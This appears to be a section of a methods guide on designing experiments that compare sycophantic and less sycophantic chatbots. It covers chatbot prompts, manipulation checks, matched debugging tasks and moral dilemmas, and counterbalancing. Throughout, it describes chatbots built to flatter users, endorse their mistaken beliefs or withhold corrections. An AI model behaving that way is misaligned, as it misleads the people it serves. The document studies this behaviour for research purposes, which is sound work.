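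The neutral chatbot's prompt described an "objective and analytical friend" who offers "cold analysis" of both options and, when necessary, argues for the alternative so that users will reconsider. All three prompts specified replies of five to eight sentences with natural follow-up questions. This roughly controlled length, but not warmth or the amount of challenge. One participant complained that the neutral chatbot "kept opposing" them.

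The wording of the replies confirms that the neutral chatbot differed from the passive one mainly in presenting the other side, as both used little praise. Ryu and colleagues counted certain expressions in all 514 chatbot messages. Words of praise such as "admirable" appeared 1.24 times per message in the active style, 0.12 times in the passive style and 0.14 times in the neutral style. Constructions that set one side against the other appeared 0.59 times per message in the neutral style and less than 0.1 times in the others.

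Comparing the passive chatbot with the neutral one comes close to isolating the effect of withholding counterarguments, while comparing it with the active one shows what praise and disparagement of the alternative add. Participants reported less open-minded thinking with either sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, and Ryu and colleagues found no significant difference between the active and passive chatbots. This suggests that the neutral chatbot's counterarguments mattered more than the active chatbot's praise.

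Ibrahim and colleagues built a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed people, one that challenged them, and a neutral one, so that they could separate the effects of affirming and challenging. All three used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The researchers used a single system prompt to instruct the sycophantic chatbot to support the user's views.

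The neutral chatbot took more work to build because a model without instructions tends to validate the user. It first drafted a reply using a neutral system prompt, and a second call to the model then removed any remaining validation or affirmation. For the challenging chatbot, the researchers used the same system prompt and inserted a hidden earlier exchange in which the user appeared to ask the chatbot to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

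Rewriting replies with a second model call may delay them or make them blander. If only one chatbot's replies are rewritten, the chatbots will then differ in more than sycophancy. Researchers could also rewrite the sycophantic chatbot's replies, with an instruction to leave the stance unchanged. Removing all affirmation also removes deserved affirmation. A chatbot that won't tell a participant that a sensible plan is sensible is less agreeable than the facts warrant, which makes the difference between the chatbots larger than sycophancy alone would.

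A simpler way to make a chatbot less sycophantic may be to instruct it to rephrase the user's input as a question before responding. The UK AI Security Institute reports that this can reduce sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The finding comes from single replies to artificial prompts on matters without a clear factual answer, so it needs testing in longer conversations. The institute also found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. Participants who express themselves forcefully may therefore get a more sycophantic chatbot than others in the same condition, which is another reason to use a standard opening message.

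### What each comparison estimates

A simple model helps to show what these choices do to the result. Suppose that an outcome, such as the accuracy of someone's beliefs, depends on how much validation *V*, correct information *K* and challenge *C* the chatbot provides, and that the effects add up. The average difference between the sycophantic chatbot and its comparison is then

*D* = *v*Δ*V* + *k*Δ*K* + *c*Δ*C*,

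where each Δ is the difference between the chatbots in that ingredient, and *v*, *k* and *c* are the effects of one unit of each. The experiment measures only *D*. It gives the effect of validation alone if Δ*K* and Δ*C* are zero.

In the debugging experiment, Δ*K* was far from zero because the low version corrected mistakes and the high version concealed the corrections. If validation lowered a quiz score by 5 points and the missing correction lowered it by 15, the experiment would show only the combined difference of 20. That total still answers a practical question, since real sycophancy about facts also deprives people of corrections, but it does not show that being told "you're right" lowered the scores.

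A researcher can separate the effects of validation and correction by building four chatbots: one that validates and corrects, one that only validates, one that only corrects, and one that does neither. Combining validation with correction is quite natural, and Bo and colleagues' example of the low-sycophancy version opens with "Great idea" before it turns to the misconceptions. However, a within-subjects experiment would then need four comparable tasks and a much longer session.

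| Comparison | What differs besides validation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| High against low sycophancy (Bo and colleagues) | The low version supplies corrections based on the solutions | How much worse is an agreeable tutor than a well-informed one that corrects? |
| Active against neutral (Ryu and colleagues) | The neutral chatbot is cooler and argues for the alternative | How does one-sided support compare with two-sided analysis? |
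| Passive against neutral (Ryu and colleagues) | Little praise in either, but only the neutral chatbot presents the other side | What does withholding counterarguments do? |
| Sycophantic against neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | The neutral chatbot presents several perspectives but takes no side | What does active affirmation add? |
| More sycophantic against baseline (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Fewer opposing considerations | What if ordinary assistants became more sycophantic? |
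| Either chatbot against no chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | The whole conversation, including its information and the time it takes | Is this advice better or worse than none? |

Even the neutral chatbot built by Ibrahim and colleagues does not make Δ*C* exactly zero, since hearing several perspectives can unsettle someone who held only one. It comes closer to zero than a chatbot that argues back, and the separate challenging chatbot lets researchers measure the effect of arguing back.

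Comparing two chatbots only with each other doesn't show whether either did harm. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, relative to having no chatbot, the baseline chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while the more sycophantic version had no significant effect. Without the no-chatbot control, they would have seen only that people ended up further apart after the more sycophantic chatbot than after the baseline. They might easily have concluded, wrongly, that sycophantic advice drives people to extremes.

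In the debugging experiment, participants' programs barely improved with the highly sycophantic chatbot, but nobody measured how much the same students would have improved by working alone for 15 minutes. They might have done better without the chatbot, or just as badly.

One weakness of a control without a chatbot is that people in it spend less time on the decision. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted three minutes, and three minutes of thought might change a choice whatever the chatbot says. They argue that extra thinking time doesn't explain the effects, because the effects were no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer and they varied with what the chatbot said. Having control participants wait, or write down their own reasons, would test this more directly. An unrelated conversation, like the one about cats and dogs in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, takes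 up the time but may also distract people from the decision.

### Checking what participants received

A manipulation check has to cover the live conversations as well as a benchmark, because a benchmark only tests how the chatbots answer prepared questions. Participants may ask different questions, or say so little that the chatbots have nothing to be sycophantic about. Ryu and colleagues excluded one of their 32 recruits because the conversation logs showed too little engagement to distinguish the conditions.

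Bo and colleagues coded every chatbot reply from the sessions and found that the high-sycophancy version confirmed users' beliefs significantly more often (*z* = 5.05, *p* < 0.0001). Participants put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots (*z* = 0.64, *p* = 0.52). A difference there would have given one chatbot more chances to endorse or correct mistakes. However, one of the two coders had designed the chatbots and run the sessions, so the coding was not independent of the experiment.

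Conlon and Schwardmann had too many conversations (10,000) to rate by hand, so they used a model and checked it against four research assistants on 160 conversations. The model agreed with the assistants on 79.0% of judgements about whether the chatbot had raised a consideration, and the assistants agreed with each other on 72.9%. The correlation between two assistants' ratings was only 0.22 for flattery, compared with 0.42 for agreement. Counting specific arguments is evidently more reliable than rating flattery overall.

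Participants can do the rating themselves. Ryu and colleagues asked for three ratings on a seven-point scale after each conversation:

| Participants' rating | Active | Passive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active support | 6.42 | 5.07 | 3.87 |
| Avoidance of judgement | 3.07 | 4.36 | 3.26 |
| Objectivity | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.71 |

Each chatbot scored highest on the quality it was supposed to have. But participants also found the passive one fairly supportive, and it did not use significantly more phrases deferring to the user's autonomy than the others (*p* = 0.171). It differed from them mostly in what it left out. The tests of wording treat the 514 messages as independent, although they come from only 93 conversations, so the smaller differences are less certain than their *p*-values suggest.

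Ibrahim and colleagues combined all these approaches. They ran benchmarks before the studies, used a model to judge a sample of the conversations and asked participants for ratings. Each method can reveal a failure that the others miss. For example, a model judge may detect validation that participants overlook, or rate a reply as neutral when participants feel validated by it.

Researchers can use the eight-item questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), which was developed with 877 people who read conversations between a user and a chatbot. Its items measure uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint and failing to question it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). Chatbots told to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three than chatbots told to challenge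 the user, whether people or language models rated them. Separate scores for the three can show whether a prompt meant to change only agreement has also made the chatbot more flattering or enthusiastic.

The scale doesn't require a known right answer, so it suits moral and personal topics but is less useful elsewhere. A chatbot that agrees with a correct diagnosis can score as high on uncritical agreement as one that agrees with a mistake, so an experiment like the debugging one would still need a check on accuracy. Rehani and colleagues also found that people who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic tended to see it as more empathetic. Identical instructions on tone may therefore not be enough to hold warmth constant, and researchers who want to do so should measure it separately.

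In a within-subjects experiment, participants who have just rated the first chatbot for flattery will be looking for it in the second. The safest course is to have other people rate the transcripts, or to ask participants for their ratings only after the last round.

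## Choosing tasks that limit learning from one round to the next

By the second round, participants know more than they did in the first. They have picked up something about the subject, they have seen the researcher's questions, and they have practised getting useful answers from a chatbot. Each kind of learning needs its own control:

| What participants learn | Example from debugging | Control |
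|---|---|---|
| The subject matter | Which setting compensates for unbalanced data | A different problem for each chatbot |
| The questionnaire | That outliers might be worth looking for | Parallel question sets, meaning different questions of similar difficulty |
| How to use a chatbot | That a specific question gets a better answer than a vague one | A warm-up before the first round |

People can learn some of this in an hour. In *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), eight novices used ChatGPT to debug an early version of the income program. All eight believed they had learned something, though mostly details such as the names of a random forest's settings. Five said they would write their prompts differently if they did the task again, for instance by giving more context.

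A warm-up should include practice with a chatbot as well as with the software. The warm-up in the debugging experiment introduced the notebook for editing code, while Ryu and colleagues had participants practise the conversation on a brief dilemma such as the trolley problem. The researcher also has to decide how the practice chatbot behaves, because a flattering one would expose participants to an extra round of sycophancy. Practising on factual questions mostly avoids this, because they give the chatbot no opinion to endorse.

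### How separate the two debugging programs are

*The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (2022) reports an experiment in which programmers extended software that contained either many or few accumulated shortcuts. The researchers set a useful standard for matched tasks by choosing two scenarios that were similar enough to compare fairly but different enough that nobody could easily adapt the solution of one to the other.

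Bo and colleagues had the same aim when they chose four errors for each program, listed here in rough order of severity:

| Income program (random forest) | Wine program (logistic regression) |
|---|---|
| Severe class imbalance, at ten to one | Features on very different scales |
| Overfitting, because nothing limits the model's complexity | Underfitting, because the penalty on complexity is too strong |
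| No shuffling before the split into training and test data | Mild class imbalance, at 55 to 45 |
| Categories, such as occupation, in an unsuitable format | Extreme outliers in the training data |

They altered the public datasets to create some of these problems, for example by changing the size of the numbers in the wine data.

The two programs share a problem, class imbalance, and a proposed solution, setting `class_weight` to "balanced". A participant who learns this solution in the first round can reuse it in the second. The less sycophantic chatbot is more likely to teach it, so the benefit in the second round depends on which chatbot the participant used first.

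The likely misconceptions overlap even more. The inference model's guide to what students might get wrong lists seven misconceptions for each program, and six are the same. These six include the beliefs that the main goal is higher accuracy and that changing the random seed will help. Once a chatbot has corrected one of them, the participant is less likely to bring it to the next program, so the other chatbot has less chance to endorse it.

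Other lessons from one program are wrong for the other. Rescaling the features makes no difference to the random forest but is the most important fix for the logistic regression. If the less sycophantic chatbot persuades someone to rescale the wine data, they may then propose the same for the income data, and the more sycophantic chatbot will endorse the proposal. If they work on the programs in the opposite order, they may learn from the first chatbot that scale is irrelevant, and the second will endorse that mistake. In both cases, good advice in the first round creates a misconception for the sycophantic chatbot to reinforce, which could make sycophancy look more harmful than it is.

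Shared solutions can have the opposite effect. If the first chatbot teaches someone to correct class imbalance, they may do well with the sycophantic chatbot in the second round despite its poor advice, which makes sycophancy look less harmful. These distortions may not cancel out, so it is better to choose problems that share neither solutions nor tempting mistakes. Debugging a random forest and repairing a database query would overlap less, but performance on them would be harder to compare.

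### Matching difficulty

Matched tasks should also leave similar room for improvement. If nearly everyone or nobody solves one of them, the chatbot can hardly affect performance on it. Unequal difficulty adds noise, though it does not by itself favour either chatbot if each is paired equally often with each task.

Five machine-learning students of various levels tested the programs before the debugging experiment. They had no connection with the research team and did not take part in the main experiment. Their sessions helped Bo and colleagues clarify the instructions and check that the errors suited novices.

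Five people are too few to show that two programs are equally hard. In the main experiment, the difference between a participant's two improvement scores had a standard deviation of about 65 percentage points, calculated from the published test. With that much variation, if five people each tried both programs, the estimated difference in difficulty would have a margin of error of about ±80 points.

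The programs also differ in whether a correct repair shows an immediate benefit. In the wine program, correcting the imbalance or the penalty has no evident effect until the participant has rescaled the features, so a participant may make the right change, see no improvement and undo it. Nothing in the guide to the income program suggests a similar obstacle.

To compare performance on the two programs, Bo and colleagues converted each score into a share of the possible improvement:

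relative improvement = (*F*₁ − *F*₁ of the unrepaired model) / (*F*₁ of the best known model − *F*₁ of the unrepaired model).

*F*₁ measures performance and is higher when a model finds more of the cases of interest, such as people with high incomes, and raises fewer false alarms. In the earlier study with eight novices, the unrepaired model scored 0.16 and the best one about 0.32. A participant who reached 0.28 would have made 75% of the possible improvement, and one whose changes reduced the score to 0 would have −100%. Converting scores to percentages this way puts both programs on the same scale, but a gain of 50% may still be harder to achieve on one than on the other.

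The belief quiz showed no clear difference in difficulty. After adjusting for starting beliefs and other factors, final scores on the scale from −100 to 100 were 1.5 points higher for the income program (standard error 4.1). This rules out a very large difference but not one of several points.

### Answering the same quiz four times

Participants rated the same twelve statements before and after each conversation, so they saw every statement four times. Reusing them meant that differences in wording could not make one quiz harder than the other. To discourage people from simply repeating their answers, Bo and colleagues chose statements whose truth mostly depended on the program:

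| Status of the statement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True for both programs | 2 | The main goal is to improve the test *F*₁ score |
| False for both | 2 | The balance of the dataset does not affect performance |
| True for income, false for wine | 4 | A primary problem is that the dataset is unbalanced |
| False for income, true for wine | 4 | The training dataset has outliers |

Someone who repeated the first program's correct answers for the second would get only four of the twelve right, fewer than the six expected from guessing. But people can still learn from the statements. A student who would never have thought of outliers may look for them after reading that the data might contain some.

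Bo and colleagues recognised that true statements could serve as hints, so they asked participants to write down their own hypotheses before the quiz and warned them not to rely on the statements. This safeguard works only in the first round, because participants have already read all twelve statements twice when they write hypotheses for the second program.

Parallel question sets would mostly solve this problem. The researcher could write roughly 24 statements, pair them by related topic, and randomly assign one statement from each pair to each round. Participants would then learn less from the first quiz about the second program. The researcher would need to test that the paired statements are equally difficult, and participants would still see each statement twice within a round.

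The answer key also needs checking. "A primary problem is that the dataset is unbalanced" counts as false for the wine program, although mild imbalance is one of its planted errors, so the right answer depends on the word "primary". Some ambiguity was deliberate, because the researchers wanted people to express different degrees of confidence. But "The data loading code contains a misstep" counts as true for the income program, presumably because the data are split without shuffling. The inference model's guide, however, lists doubts about loading the data as misguided. A participant could therefore hold a belief that is scored as correct in the quiz but that the less sycophantic chatbot tries to change.

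### Giving the chatbot a belief to agree with

A suitable task must also lead participants to reveal what they think. The debugging experiment needed written hypotheses for this reason, because the two chatbots gave much the same help when answering open requests.

Suppose sycophancy does harm only when a user's message contains a mistaken belief, and does the same amount of harm each time. If the hypothesis step raises the share of these messages from 20% to 60%, it triples the effect of sycophancy on the session. The experiment is then much more likely to detect the effect, but it overstates the harm the same chatbot would do to people who mostly ask open questions.

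How much a hypothesis step overstates the harm depends on how people ask for help when nobody instructs them. In Bo and colleagues' earlier study, some participants asked for a specific thing, such as code to standardise the features, which is unnecessary for a random forest. Others asked what was wrong with the code and followed ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who mostly asked ChatGPT to find the problem and followed its suggestions generally did worse, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of knowledge. A hypothesis step may therefore change the behaviour of the least knowledgeable participants most, because it asks them to state beliefs that they would not otherwise have told a chatbot.

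Other experiments record the participant's view in ways that suit their tasks. Ryu and colleagues asked people to start the conversation by completing the sentence "My current choice is ___ because ___". In the email experiment by Naveed and Fain, participants first had to write a draft without help, and the website blocked pasting. Asking for feedback on one's own draft is a normal use of a chatbot, so this requirement probably reduces realism less than asking a programmer to list hypotheses.

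The form of the statement also matters. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that earlier research found models more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and most sycophantic towards expressions of conviction. The same chatbot may therefore be more sycophantic towards "I'm sure it's overfitting" than "Could it be overfitting?" Giving participants a sentence to complete makes their messages more alike.

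Researchers who want both a strong test and a realistic estimate can randomly assign half of the participants to write hypotheses for both programs and the other half to write none. An easier option is to let pilot participants use the chatbot freely, then count how many of their messages contain a mistaken belief. The count would at least show how far the main experiment departs from ordinary use.

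### Dilemmas with no correct answer

Ryu and colleagues chose dilemmas that have no solution, so participants could not learn one in one round and use it in the next. They looked for realistic situations with two distinct options, each violating some moral requirement. In the first, a friend has confessed to a hit-and-run, and an innocent man is on trial for it. In the second, the participant sees a friend's fiancé checking into a hotel with another woman three months before the wedding. In the third, the participant must choose between rescuing a homeless sibling and keeping the money saved for their own marriage.

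Ideas can still carry over from one dilemma to another. The first two are both about whether to keep a secret or reveal it. If a neutral chatbot mentions the people silence would harm, the participant may apply the same reasoning to the next secret. Someone who has just decided to report a friend to the police may also want to appear consistent. Three dilemmas about different values would have overlapped less.

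Participants can learn from the questionnaire even when there are no right answers. After each conversation, they rated ten statements about their open-mindedness, including one about whether they had considered that they might be wrong. From the second round on, they could expect these questions, and some may have tried harder to be open-minded. Asking for the ratings only after the last conversation would remove this cue, but participants would have to rely more on memory.

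Ryu and colleagues found no clear sign that the chatbots' effects depended on the dilemma (the interaction was not significant). But the 31 participants produced 93 conversations, about ten for each pairing of chatbot and dilemma, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The dilemmas also left little room for people to change their choice, which they did in only three of 93 conversations (3.2%). A researcher who wants to study such changes should use a pilot to find dilemmas on which people are divided and unsure.

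### Sampling many tasks

The debugging experiment can show that sycophancy affected work on the two programs tested, but not that it affects debugging in general. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes this as the difference between a simple effect in the one setting tested and a main effect across settings. Adding participants makes the estimate for those two programs more precise, but does not show what would happen with a third program.

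Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true effect across all the tasks one might have used, *K* the number of tasks and *N* the number of participants. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

SE = √(*τ*²/*K* + *s*²/*N*),

where *s* reflects the variation between participants and the noise in their answers. Recruiting more people reduces only the second term. If *τ* is 0.2 standard deviations, two tasks leave a standard error of at least 0.14 however many people take part, while thirty tasks reduce that minimum to 0.04.

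Conlon and Schwardmann took their thirty tasks from a set that other economists had published, leaving out only one. This stopped them from picking tasks on which they expected a particular result. In 24 of the tasks, participants could earn money from their decisions. In one, for example, they could win $3 by correctly revising a probability in light of new evidence. Unlike the hypothetical dilemmas, tasks with real payments give people a reason to question flattering advice.

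The results show that a small selection of tasks could have been misleading. On average, the baseline chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The estimates for 25 of the 30 tasks were in that direction, and the other five were in the opposite direction. In one of those five, people stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, and the chatbot appeared to push them further apart (*p* = 0.054). A researcher who used only that task might have concluded that ordinary chatbots polarise decisions. Of the 435 possible pairs of tasks, 135 (31%) include at least one of those five. Some of the variation between tasks is chance, since only about 500 people did each one, but a researcher with two tasks would have no good way to tell how much.

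A large set of tasks also limits the damage from a faulty one. The wording of the carbon offset task seems to have led people who valued the offset less to give higher answers, but Conlon and Schwardmann report that this changed none of their conclusions. The same mistake in the debugging experiment would have spoiled half the data.

Using many tasks supports a general claim only if the analysis accounts for the variation between them. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that a conclusion about other tasks requires a model that treats the tasks, like the participants, as a sample. The main margins of error that Conlon and Schwardmann report account for the sampling of participants but not of tasks. The consistency of their results across tasks partly makes up for this. If each task were equally likely to point either way,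 at least 25 of 30 would point the same way less than once in a thousand experiments. Even so, the tasks represent decisions that interest economists, not everything people discuss with chatbots.

Ten short decisions fit into an hour, while two debugging tasks take up to 90 minutes. A researcher can still include more debugging tasks without giving each person more work, by having each participant debug two programs drawn from a set of six. The results would support a broader claim than if everyone debugged the same two.

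Researchers can also set rules for random draws. *Privacy as a Planned Behavior* (2021) reports a survey in which each participant judged eight random scenarios. The researchers redrew any set that omitted any of the 11 features they were studying. Researchers studying sycophancy could similarly redraw any pair of programs that shared an error.

### A checklist for piloting matched tasks

- **Look for overlap.** List the errors, solutions and likely misconceptions for each task, and replace any that appear in more than one.
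- **Compare difficulty.** Have people try every task, and record their scores and times. Replace tasks that almost everyone or almost no one can do. Use more than five people if the tasks need to be closely matched.
- **Measure learning directly.** Give some pilot participants the same ordinary chatbot in both rounds, with the order of the tasks varied. Any average improvement in the second round then comes from practice or other changes over time, not from a change of chatbot.
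- **Check the answer key.** Ask two experts to answer the quiz independently, and rewrite statements on which they disagree. Make sure that the key agrees with any guide the chatbot receives.
- **Look for hints in the quiz.** Ask people to list possible problems with a program, some before and some after reading the statements. If the second group finds many more, make the statements less revealing.
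- **Read the opening messages.** Count how many state a belief, and how many of those beliefs are wrong. If there are too few for the chatbots to behave differently, add a hypothesis step or a sentence to complete.
- **Test the warm-up.** After the first task, ask what participants would do differently next time. If they mostly mention prompting, give them more practice with a chatbot before the first round.
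- **Rehearse the whole session.** The researchers behind *Privacy as a Planned Behavior* first tested their survey on six colleagues, who found unclear questions and faults in the software. They then ran it with ten online participants to estimate its length and cost.
- **Keep the samples separate.** Exclude everyone who took part in the pilot from the main experiment, because they have already seen the tasks.

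## Ordering chatbots and tasks, and checking for carryover

Each participant has to use one chatbot before the other, however well the researcher matches the tasks. Counterbalancing controls for practice effects but not for differential carryover, so the researcher also needs to know where carryover comes from and whether the experiment could detect it.

### Two chatbots and two tasks

The 24 participants of the debugging experiment divide evenly among its four sequences:

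| Sequence | Round 1 | Round 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sycophancy, income program | Low sycophancy, wine program | 6 |
| 2 | High sycophancy, wine program | Low sycophancy, income program | 6 |
| 3 | Low sycophancy, income program | High sycophancy, wine program | 6 |
| 4 | Low sycophancy, wine program | High sycophancy, income program | 6 |

Each chatbot comes first for 12 people and second for the other 12, and each is used on each program by 12 people. In describing their procedure, Bo and colleagues do not say how many people were actually in each sequence.

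Using only two of the four sequences can make the results ambiguous. In sequences 1 and 4, the high-sycophancy chatbot is always paired with the income program, so a difference in difficulty between the programs would look like an effect of sycophancy. Sequences 1 and 3 avoid this problem, but everyone then starts with the income program. If scores are higher on the wine program, the researcher can't tell whether that program is easier or people have had practice.

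To keep the number of people in each sequence equal, the researcher can shuffle the four sequences again for every four people who arrive. If the researcher instead draws each person's sequence independently at random, the chance that 24 people will split evenly, with six in each sequence, is less than 1%. When someone drops out, their replacement should get the same sequence.

### What counterbalancing removes

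Some algebra shows what this achieves. Let *H* and *L* be the average scores that the high- and low-sycophancy chatbots would produce in a first round. Let *g* be the gain from practice in the second round, and *t* the extra points that people score on the income program because it is easier. Finally, let *c*ₕ and *c*ₗ be the carryover into the second round from having used the high or the low chatbot in the first. The high-minus-low difference in each sequence is then:

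| Sequence | Average high-minus-low difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | (*H* − *L*) + *t* − *g* − *c*ₕ |
| 2 | (*H* − *L*) − *t* − *g* − *c*ₕ |
| 3 | (*H* − *L*) − *t* + *g* + *c*ₗ |
| 4 | (*H* − *L*) + *t* + *g* + *c*ₗ |

The average of the four is

average *D* = (*H* − *L*) − (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ)/2.

The difference between programs and the gain from practice both cancel. Carryover also cancels if both chatbots leave the same amount, because it then acts like practice. Otherwise, half the difference between the two carryovers remains, because each chatbot's carryover affects only the people who used that chatbot first.

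Suppose that the true effect of sycophancy on a belief score is −20 points and practice adds 10. The high-sycophancy chatbot leaves no carryover, but the low-sycophancy one teaches people something that is worth 8 points on the next program. Leaving aside the difference between programs, the two orders give

high first: −20 − 10 − 0 = −30,

low first: −20 + 10 + 8 = −2,

and the average is −16. Sycophancy appears a fifth less harmful than it is. If the lesson from the low chatbot instead misled people about the next program, as advice about rescaling features could in the debugging tasks, its carryover might be −8. The average would then be −24, and sycophancy would appear more harmful than it is.

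Practice effects cancel only if the two orders are weighted equally. Without carryover, the orders in this example would give −30 and −10. If 14 people started with the high chatbot and 10 with the low one, the average across all participants would be −21.7 instead of −20. Averaging each order separately and then averaging the two results removes this error.

First-round data contain no practice or carryover effects, so comparing the two groups in that round gives −20 on average. This comparison is less precise because it is between different people. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, it would need four times as many people to be as precise as the comparison that uses both rounds.

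With 24 people, the standard error would be about 10 points using the first round alone and 5 using both rounds. Carryover adds a 4-point error to the estimate from both rounds, but that estimate would still typically be closer to the truth, with a root-mean-square error of about 6.5 points compared with 10. The first round alone becomes more accurate only above roughly 120 people. In an experiment the size of the debugging one, discarding the second round to avoid carryover would therefore typically make the estimate less accurate.

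### Three or more chatbots

Three chatbots have six possible orders, but a Latin square needs only three of them for each chatbot to appear once in each position. For the chatbots in the moral-dilemma experiment, the square could be active–passive–neutral, passive–neutral–active and neutral–active–passive. In these orders, the passive chatbot comes straight after the active one whenever it is not first, and the neutral chatbot never does. If lavish praise makes the next chatbot seem cold, only the passive chatbot will be affected.

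A Williams square is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which each chatbot also immediately follows every other chatbot equally often. Three chatbots require all six possible orders, but four chatbots require only four orders, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. This would suit an experiment that uses four chatbots to separate validation from correction.

In a Williams square, each chatbot follows different chatbots across participants, so with enough people the researcher can estimate carryover and adjust for it. Without that adjustment, some carryover remains because no chatbot follows itself. If there are three chatbots and carryover lasts for one round, an unadjusted comparison of two of them includes a third of the difference between their carryovers.

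The tasks need balancing as well. Combining six orders of chatbots with six orders of dilemmas would give 36 sequences, but six well-chosen ones are enough:

| Sequence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active, crime | Passive, infidelity | Neutral, sibling |
| 2 | Passive, sibling | Neutral, crime | Active, infidelity |
| 3 | Neutral, infidelity | Active, sibling | Passive, crime |
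| 4 | Neutral, sibling | Passive, infidelity | Active, crime |
| 5 | Active, infidelity | Neutral, crime | Passive, sibling |
| 6 | Passive, crime | Active, sibling | Neutral, infidelity |

Every chatbot appears twice in each position, twice with each dilemma and twice after each of the other chatbots.

This scheme requires the number of participants to be a multiple of six. Ryu and colleagues kept 31 of their 32 recruits. Because 31 is prime, the sequences could not have had equal numbers of participants unless everyone had a different sequence. The most even split across six sequences would be five people in five of them and six people in the other. Keeping the excluded participant would not have helped, because 32 is not divisible by six or three.

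One extra person has little effect. If scores rose by 10 points between the first and third rounds, the imbalance would shift a comparison of two chatbots by at most about 0.3 points. A looser method of assignment could bias the comparison more. Ryu and colleagues describe the chatbots as "randomly counterbalanced", which doesn't specify whether each order had a quota. If each person had drawn one of the six orders independently, some orders could easily have had three people and others eight.

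*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI help in bargaining, used all six possible orders of its three conditions. People traded coloured chips in groups of three over three games. In one game the AI recommended moves, in another it commented on the player's own plan, and in another it acted on the player's behalf. Members of a group played together, so they all had to follow the same order, and the researchers excluded the whole group if anyone failed to finish. That left 243 of the 324 people recruited, in 81 groups, with 13 to 15 groups for each order. Other studies that run sessions in groups are likely to have similar losses, and can keep the orders balanced by recruiting more groups for those that fall behind.

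### Random order over many tasks

Using every possible order is impractical when each person does ten tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann instead randomised the order. Each participant made three decisions without a chatbot, three with the baseline chatbot, three with the more sycophantic one, and one more in a condition picked at random.

This allows 12,600 orders of conditions, even before counting the tasks, so most never occurred among the 1,510 participants. But each person experienced each condition three or four times, so a stubborn or trusting participant contributed almost equally to all three. Each condition also fell in each of the ten positions about 500 times, enough for practice effects to average out.

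Randomizing each person's order independently would be a poor choice for a small experiment with two rounds. With 24 people, the same chatbot would come first for 16 or more of them about 15% of the time.

Having many rounds also reduces the error from short-lived carryover. In a two-round experiment, the second chatbot always follows the other one. In the experiment on economic decisions, a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot, unless it came first, had about a 37% chance of coming straight after a baseline conversation and a 27% chance of coming straight after another of its own kind. If carryover lasts for one decision, the comparison of the two chatbots contains only about 9% of the difference between their carryovers, instead of half as in a two-round experiment. In the worked example, the error would shrink from 4 points to 0.7. But if every conversation has a lasting effect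 and these effects add up, the share rises to about 45%, and the long random sequence barely reduces the error.

### Where carryover comes from

The chatbot's memory is the easiest source of carryover to eliminate. If the second conversation continues in the same window as the first, the model also receives the earlier messages and may imitate their tone. Some products also store facts about the user between conversations. Starting each round with an empty conversation and switching off stored memory prevents both problems.

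Researchers who study a continuing relationship may want the chatbot to keep a memory of each participant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave the model all of a participant's earlier conversations so that it could refer back to them. In a comparison of chatbots, this method would include the first chatbot's flattery in the second one's input.

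Participants still remember earlier conversations after the chatbot's memory is cleared. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, yet people using the sycophantic and neutral chatbots felt increasingly understood.

People also change how they ask for help. Many participants in the debugging experiment blamed their own prompting for differences between the chatbots. One believed they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought that chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions were not open-ended. A participant who concludes this after the first round may ask more open questions in the second, so the next chatbot has fewer mistaken beliefs to endorse or correct. In the bargaining experiment, people also used the AI less as play went on when deciding whether to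 accept offers, though not when making them.

Practice before the first round reduces such changes, and a standard opening message, like the one in the experiment on economic decisions, removes them from at least the start of the conversation. The researcher can also count the messages that contain a mistaken belief in each round. Bo and colleagues compared these counts between chatbots, but comparing them between rounds, separately for each order, would show whether the first chatbot had changed people's habits.

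Trust is harder to control. In the third of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered 30 reasoning questions. About half of them then discussed five of their answers with an AI adviser, while the rest saw only a one-line hint for each. For the first four answers, the adviser consistently argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. In the last conversation, it argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about, whichever side it had taken before.

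An adviser's record affected students' later trust only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the adviser with a good record talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the one with a bad record. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

People get some feedback when debugging, because they can run the code and see whether the score improves. A student whose score did not improve with the sycophantic chatbot may therefore trust the next one less. People get no such feedback on moral dilemmas, so this kind of carryover should be weaker there. The experiment by Jones and colleagues does not show that trust or distrust carries over from one chatbot to another, because students had the same adviser throughout. It also varied accuracy rather than sycophancy.

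Giving the chatbots different names and colours, and telling participants that they are separate systems, should make people less likely to judge one by the other's record. But it also invites them to look for differences. Researchers can also withhold scores until the end, except in tasks that need them, such as debugging. Neither step helps if a bad experience has made someone distrust chatbots in general.

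Researchers cannot fully prevent contrast, where a chatbot seems harsh because the previous one was flattering, or the reverse. A break or an unrelated task might weaken the impression, but participants will still remember the first chatbot. They can also carry over what they have learned about the subject, although this knowledge is less useful when the tasks have different solutions and different tempting mistakes. Only the first round is certain to be free of both effects.

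### Order effects and what they mean

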